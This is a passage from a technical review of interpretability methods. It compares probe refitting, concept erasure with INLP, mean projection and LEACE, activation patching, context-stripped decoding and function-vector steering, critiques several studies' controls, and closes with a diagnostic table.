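With the logistic direction deleted, a new linear classifier can still get three of the four statements right by putting its threshold between −2.5 and −1.5. INLP would therefore delete the direction $(1, 1)$ too, leaving every statement at $(0, 0)$ and removing the topic as well as the truth. Mean projection and LEACE each remove the truth in one step and keep the topic readable. LEACE leaves exactly what the topic contributed and moves each activation by a squared distance of 1, compared with an average of 5 for mean projection.

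### Refitting the probe after the removal

Many researchers delete only the first probe's direction, without repeating the process. If the model's accuracy drops, they conclude that it needed the label, and otherwise that the label was unused. *Refit the Probe* trains a new probe on the altered activations to test whether the deletion removes the label at all. Its main experiments use small transformers, Mamba models and recurrent networks with four layers of width 128. The models' tasks are to track the parity of a binary string, the result of a series of permutations, or the current depth of nested brackets.

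After one direction was deleted, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. Its accuracy recovered even after every direction the first probe used was deleted. In the transformer trained on brackets, deleting one direction at the first layer reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third, but the new probe scored 1.000. So losing the label couldn't have caused the drop, which shows only that the model is sensitive to a disturbance in that direction.

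The paper then runs the full INLP procedure and reports the relative drop, which is 1 if the model falls to chance:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

Deleting a single direction had reduced performance on parity and permutations by at most 4.9%. Removing the subspace found by INLP reduced it by between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 0.039. The paper concludes that the models rely on representations that had looked unused to do most of the task.

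Nearly all of these deletions were at the last layer, where the output layer is close to a linear classifier. If no linear classifier can recover the parity there, the model can hardly output it, so the large drops are almost guaranteed and we learn little about the models from them. They are still a useful check on the method, because we know in advance that the model needs the label at that point, and deleting a single direction failed to detect this.

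The bracket results are more informative because several of them come from earlier layers. At the transformer's first layer, deleting 32 directions worsened the model's performance by 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random directions, so the model clearly depends on those directions. But deletion never fully removed the label, since a new probe still scored 0.31 after 100 directions were deleted (chance is 0.09).

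In one Mamba run on parity, INLP finished after removing 23 directions. A new probe then scored 0.514, but the model lost no accuracy. *Refit the Probe* interprets this as the model solving the task even though the label can't be decoded linearly. At the last layer that should be nearly impossible unless the answer is in the length of the vector, so I would first rule out a fault in the probe or the intervention.

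The paper also fine-tuned two pretrained models on parity. Deleting 256 of their 768 directions worsened performance by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random directions. The removal was again incomplete in most runs.

Despite these results, deleting one direction can sometimes be enough. In the paper's own example, the model writes a label $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. Deleting the direction of a probe that uses only the first coordinate leaves the second copy, but deleting the difference in means, which points along $(1, 1)$, removes both. The problem is that the direction came from a fitted probe. LEACE would need to delete only 1 direction for parity, 5 for the permutations and 10 for the brackets, so repeating the experiments with it would show how much of the damage came from deleting up to 100 directions.

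*Refit the Probe* also describes some practical errors:

- A probe trained on standardised coordinates needs converting before the deletion, by dividing each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation. The result may point along a direction in which the activations barely vary. The paper doesn't interpret a single-direction deletion unless the direction carries at least three times the variance of a random one.
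- The probe and the deletion must act on the same vector. They don't at the last layer if the library returns that vector already normalised.
- The layer where the probe scores highest is often the wrong place to intervene. On brackets, Pythia-160M's probe was best at layer 11, but deleting one direction did the most damage at layer 7. In Pythia-410M these were layers 22 and 9.

### Damage to other information

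In a removal test, the model may do worse because it lost other information along with the label. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) shows that INLP has this problem. In two of three cases, deleting random directions hurt the main task more than INLP did, so the drop after INLP wasn't evidence that the model used the label. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE.

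A second control gives the correct labels back to the altered model as extra input. If performance recovers, the missing labels caused the drop. In all three cases, the model recovered more after mean projection or LEACE than after INLP. The paper recommends starting with mean projection, which takes less computation, and adding LEACE when the results need checking.

LEACE is a good reply to the claim that removal is too crude to be useful, but it doesn't deal with correlated features. If most of the true statements in a data set are about topic A, removing information about truth will also remove some information about topic. Balancing the topics across true and false statements avoids this. It also helps to train a probe for a second label, such as topic, and compare its score before and after the removal.

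A removal with no effect is also hard to interpret. In the running example, deleting the unused copy of the country at layer 10 changes nothing, even though the answer depends on the country, because the model reads the country from another position. Other components can also compensate for a removal, which is called self-repair.

One way to deal with later copies is to erase the label at every layer in turn. Pagani and colleagues fit an eraser at the first layer and keep it on while they fit the next, so that each later eraser removes what has reappeared. Probes could tell high frequencies from low ones almost perfectly, but erasing this distinction raised the model's frequency error only from 137.71 to at most 140.75.

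A removal test needs a task that the model does well before the removal. Pagani and colleagues estimate that a model whose output frequency had collapsed to zero would have an error of about 145. The unaltered model's error was already close to that and had little room to rise, so the small increase doesn't show that the model hardly uses the distinction. The increase is also hard to interpret as evidence that the model does use it, because Pagani and colleagues report no random-direction control.

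### Patching one run into another

Patching avoids some of these problems because it replaces an activation with another that the model really produces. Suppose the logit of Paris minus the logit of Rome is 2.77 on "The capital of France is" and −2.77 on "The capital of Italy is". The effect of patching the vector at "is" from the Italy run into the France run is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{z_{\text{France}} - z_{\text{patched}}}{z_{\text{France}} - z_{\text{Italy}}}$$

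where $z$ is the logit difference. If patching at layer 10 leaves the difference at 2.77, the effect is 0, and the model isn't using the copy of the country that a probe finds there. If patching at layer 18 changes it to −2.2, the effect is 0.90.

A large patching effect means that the vector at that position is enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs any particular part of it. In the pretrained Mamba model from *Refit the Probe*, patching at layer 22 restored 97.5% of the logit difference on parity, although deleting any single direction there had almost no effect.

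Patching a whole vector also moves everything else it contains, so it can't show that the model uses the direction a probe found. A researcher can test this more precisely by replacing only the component along that direction. However, this patch can change the output through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs, a failure that Makelov, Lange and colleagues described in 2024 and that *Refit the Probe* mentions.

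For example, suppose a label sets the first coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$, but later layers depend only on the second coordinate, which is always 0. The direction $(1, 1)$ separates the classes perfectly. Replacing a $-1$ run's component along this direction with the component from a $+1$ run changes the vector from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, even though the model never uses the label. Patching the whole vector would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the output unchanged. If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole vector, a likely explanation is that the one-direction patch changed something that later layers use but the label does not affect.

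### Availability and readiness

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, use patching to compare what a linear probe can recover from an activation with what the model's own layers can decode from it. They tested 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 24,300 short Python programs from six families, including arithmetic, nested function calls and loops. Each program has a single-digit answer and ends with a comment such as "The value of result is", followed by an opening quotation mark.

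A linear probe at the last position measures availability. It chooses among the ten digits and an eleventh class, which is trained on programs whose answers have more than one digit. The extra class means the probe doesn't have to pick a digit when none is recoverable. Availability starts at the first layer where the probe picks the correct digit.

To measure readiness, Chen and colleagues use what they call context-stripped decoding:

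1. Run the full prompt and save the vector at the last position after layer $\ell$.
2. Run a second prompt that has the comment but not the program, and replace its last-position vector after layer $\ell$ with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers continue. They can attend to the comment but no longer to the program.
4. Subtract the logits that the second prompt gives without any replacement.
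5. Check whether the correct digit has the highest score.

The subtraction corrects for the stripped prompt's strong bias toward the digit 1. The model counts as ready at the first layer where this decoding and the probe are both correct.

The probe was correct no later than the model's own decoding in 74.2% of samples. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, readiness came 10.7 layers after availability on average, or about 38% of the network's depth. The average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth across models. Chen and colleagues call this interval brewing. The results by family, pooled over all 16 models, are:

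| Program family | Available at | Ready at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along unchanged | 10% of depth | 52% | 43% |
| Arithmetic | 19% | 45% | 30% |
| Choosing a branch | 17% | 50% | 34% |
| Function calls | 19% | 48% | 33% |
| Loops | 12% | 42% | 33% |
| The same loops written out line by line | 16% | 43% | 31% |

(The gap covers only programs that reached both points, so it isn't exactly the difference between the other two columns.)

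The gap is longest in the family that needs no arithmetic, where the answer is a digit that already appears in the program. A probe could therefore succeed as soon as that digit reaches the last position, before the model has computed which digit is the answer. A probe that predicts Paris by detecting France has the same problem. Chen and colleagues checked that their probes had converged and that the averages were stable, but a classifier given only the program's text would be a better test of this explanation.

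Readiness shows that a vector contains enough for the remaining layers to produce the answer without the original context. It doesn't show that the model has already computed the answer. If someone moves a vector that encodes France into the prompt "The capital of this country is", the remaining layers may be what retrieves Paris. These layers can also do nonlinear computation that a linear probe can't, which is one reason the model's own decoding sometimes succeeds before the probe does.

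The two measurements distinguish between failures that lower accuracy in the same way. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, going from one to three nested function calls reduced the share of programs that ever reached readiness from about 79% to 40%. In arithmetic, when the number of steps went from two to four, the share that reached readiness but then gave a wrong final answer rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. Availability came at about the same depth throughout.

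Chen and colleagues tested these categories with further interventions. Where the model had been ready but then answered wrongly, they mixed 30% of the ready vector into a slightly later layer, which corrected 47.8% of the answers on average. For programs on which the model was never ready, they mixed the first vector from which the probe predicted the correct answer into a layer near the output, which corrected 22% to 38% of the answers.

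The first of these interventions also reduced accuracy on programs that the model had answered correctly to between 60% and 96%, depending on the family. Both tests need a control that uses a vector from a program with a different answer, because a disturbance will sometimes change a wrong digit to the right one by chance.

A separate experiment on loops did include such a control. Models often do worse when a loop is written out line by line, so Chen and colleagues copied the MLP outputs of layers 25 and 26 from the loop version into the written-out version. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct answer's logit and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying only layer 26 closed 59.8% of the gap and corrected one answer. The control, which copied layer 26 from an unrelated program, closed 29.5% and corrected none. The content of the MLP output therefore matters, though less than comparing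 82.6% with 29.5% suggests.

### Whether the stripped prompt delays readiness

The gap of 10.7 layers could partly come from the method, because removing the program puts the remaining layers in an unusual situation. Chen and colleagues checked this in three ways. They tried three other stripped prompts, and the accuracy curves had an average correlation of 0.971 with the original. They also kept the full prompt and blocked attention to the program after a given layer, which gave a correlation of 0.978. Finally, they left out the subtraction, and availability still came before readiness in all 16 models.

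The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a curve that is half as high as another at every layer has a correlation of 1 with it, and a curve that rises two layers later can still correlate strongly. Comparing the layer at which each method first decodes the answer would be a more direct test.

None of these checks rules out errors in the scoring. At the last layer, no attention is left to run, so the patched logits are the model's own output and must give its own answer. Yet among programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered correctly without ever reaching readiness, context-stripped decoding was right at the last layer only 28.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that these answers depend on the original context, but that can't explain errors at the last layer. Those errors must come from either the subtraction or the non-digit class used in scoring.

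Suppose the model's logits are 5 for the digit 1 and 4 for the digit 7, and the stripped prompt alone gives 3 and 0. Subtraction leaves scores of 2 and 4, so 7 scores higher even though the model correctly answers 1. For other digits, subtraction can have the opposite effect and make readiness appear too early. In a further test with almost the same stripped prompt but no subtraction, the model's top token was correct for only 20% to 44% of programs at the layer where readiness supposedly began. This was still clearly higher than at earlier layers, where it was correct for 3% to 18%.

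The size of the gap also depends on its definition. Readiness also requires the probe to be correct, so it can never come before availability. Programs where the model's own decoding succeeds first therefore can't lower the average with a negative gap. Requiring two or three correct layers in a row left the average at around 10 layers, so brief lucky readings aren't the main cause of the gap. There is good evidence that a probe usually succeeds before the model can finish without the program, but I would not rely on 10.7 layers as the length of that delay. Anyone who repeats the analysis should report results with and without the subtraction, and check that the version without it reproduces the model's output at the last layer.

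### Steering when the lens finds no answer

A model can also respond to an intervention at a layer where no readout finds the answer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied this with function vectors. A function vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without examples. Adding a multiple of it to the residual stream can make the model do the task on a prompt without examples.

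Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming capitals or forming plurals, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 72 combinations in all. Steering counted as successful if it produced the right answer more than 10% of the time. The logit lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the first token of the answer ranked in the top ten more than 10% of the time. Both succeeded in 58 combinations, only steering in ten, only the lens in three, and neither in one. The most striking case was naming capitals with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where steering at layer 4 reached 88% and the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

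Nadaf concludes, plausibly, that function vectors encode instructions for a computation instead of answers. Applying the unembedding matrix to the vectors themselves also supports this, since it mostly gave unrelated tokens, even for vectors that steered the model with over 90% accuracy.

But the ten cases aren't good evidence that the lens missed an answer, because Nadaf applied the lens to runs without steering. Its best reading for capitals in Llama was at the output layer, where the lens's output is the model's own prediction. The model wasn't naming capitals in those runs, so there may have been no answer for the lens to find.

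The two scores also have different criteria for success. Steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens succeeded only if the answer's first token ranked highly at one position. When Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs for capitals in Llama, the highest lens score was only 7.8%. If those readings include the output layer, as the unsteered ones do, and the steering settings were similar in both tests, most of the steered answers must have come after the first generated token or in a form that the lens score didn't count.

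Nadaf also used a version of the tuned lens to check whether representational drift could explain the failures. With it, 13 of 14 gaps remained (the cases are counted slightly differently here). But its maps were diagonal, so they could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix coordinates. They couldn't correct the earlier example, in which one layer stores the scores for London and Paris in swapped positions. A tuned lens with full matrices would be a much stronger test.

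A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. The clearest recovery was of a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, where the probe's top ten predictions included the right letter 91% of the time, compared with 35% for a control with shuffled labels. Two of the other recoveries were of capitals and should be interpreted more cautiously. Nadaf tested the probes on countries left out of training, and most capitals belong to only one country, so the probes probably relied on first tokens that several capitals share.

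Nadaf describes the remaining five cases as invisible to every decoder. Three of them are about the colours of objects, which have so few common answers that even the control put the right one in its top ten at least 88% of the time. The probe could barely do better than that, so this test couldn't have detected the information. Scoring only the top answer would make the test more sensitive.

In their study of models under social pressure, Ni and Zou added the Jacobian-lens direction for the unspoken country to the activations of models that had switched to the wrong answer. This restored the original answer in both Qwen models but not in Gemma, although the lens had read the country about as well in Gemma as in the larger Qwen model. The test was exploratory, and steering may have failed in Gemma because the added vector was too weak or at the wrong layer. Still, a direction that works well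 for reading a concept may not change the model's answer when added.

### Combining a probe, a lens and an intervention

In the table below, an intervention (patching, removal or steering) has an effect if it changes the output more than its control does. When no probe succeeds, there is no probe direction to remove, so the intervention has to be patching or steering.

| Probe | Lens | Intervention | Explanations left open | Next test |
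|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Effect | The model uses the answer at this layer, or the intervention damaged something correlated with it | Probe a second label before and after; give the correct label back |
| Succeeds | Fails | Effect | The model uses the information in a form that the output layer doesn't read, or uses an earlier step such as the country | Apply a corrected lens; track the intermediate step as well as the answer |
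| Succeeds | Succeeds | No effect | The removal was incomplete, another position holds a copy, or later components compensated | Refit the probe; erase at all later layers; repeat the attribution on the altered run |
| Succeeds | Fails | No effect | The information is unused, the probe detects a surface cue, or the removal was incomplete | Refit the probe; compare it with a text-only classifier; patch the whole vector |
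| Fails | Succeeds | Either | The probe has too little data or too strong a penalty, or the lens favours this token on every prompt | Plot the probe's score against the number of examples; run the lens on a prompt with a different answer |
| Fails | Fails | Effect | The encoding is nonlinear, or the intervention made the model compute an answer that wasn't there before | Train a nonlinear probe with a control task; compare readouts with and without the intervention, using the same score |
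| Fails | Fails | No effect | The information hasn't reached this position, or the tests are too weak to detect it | Test other positions and later layers; calculate the smallest signal that the probe could detect |
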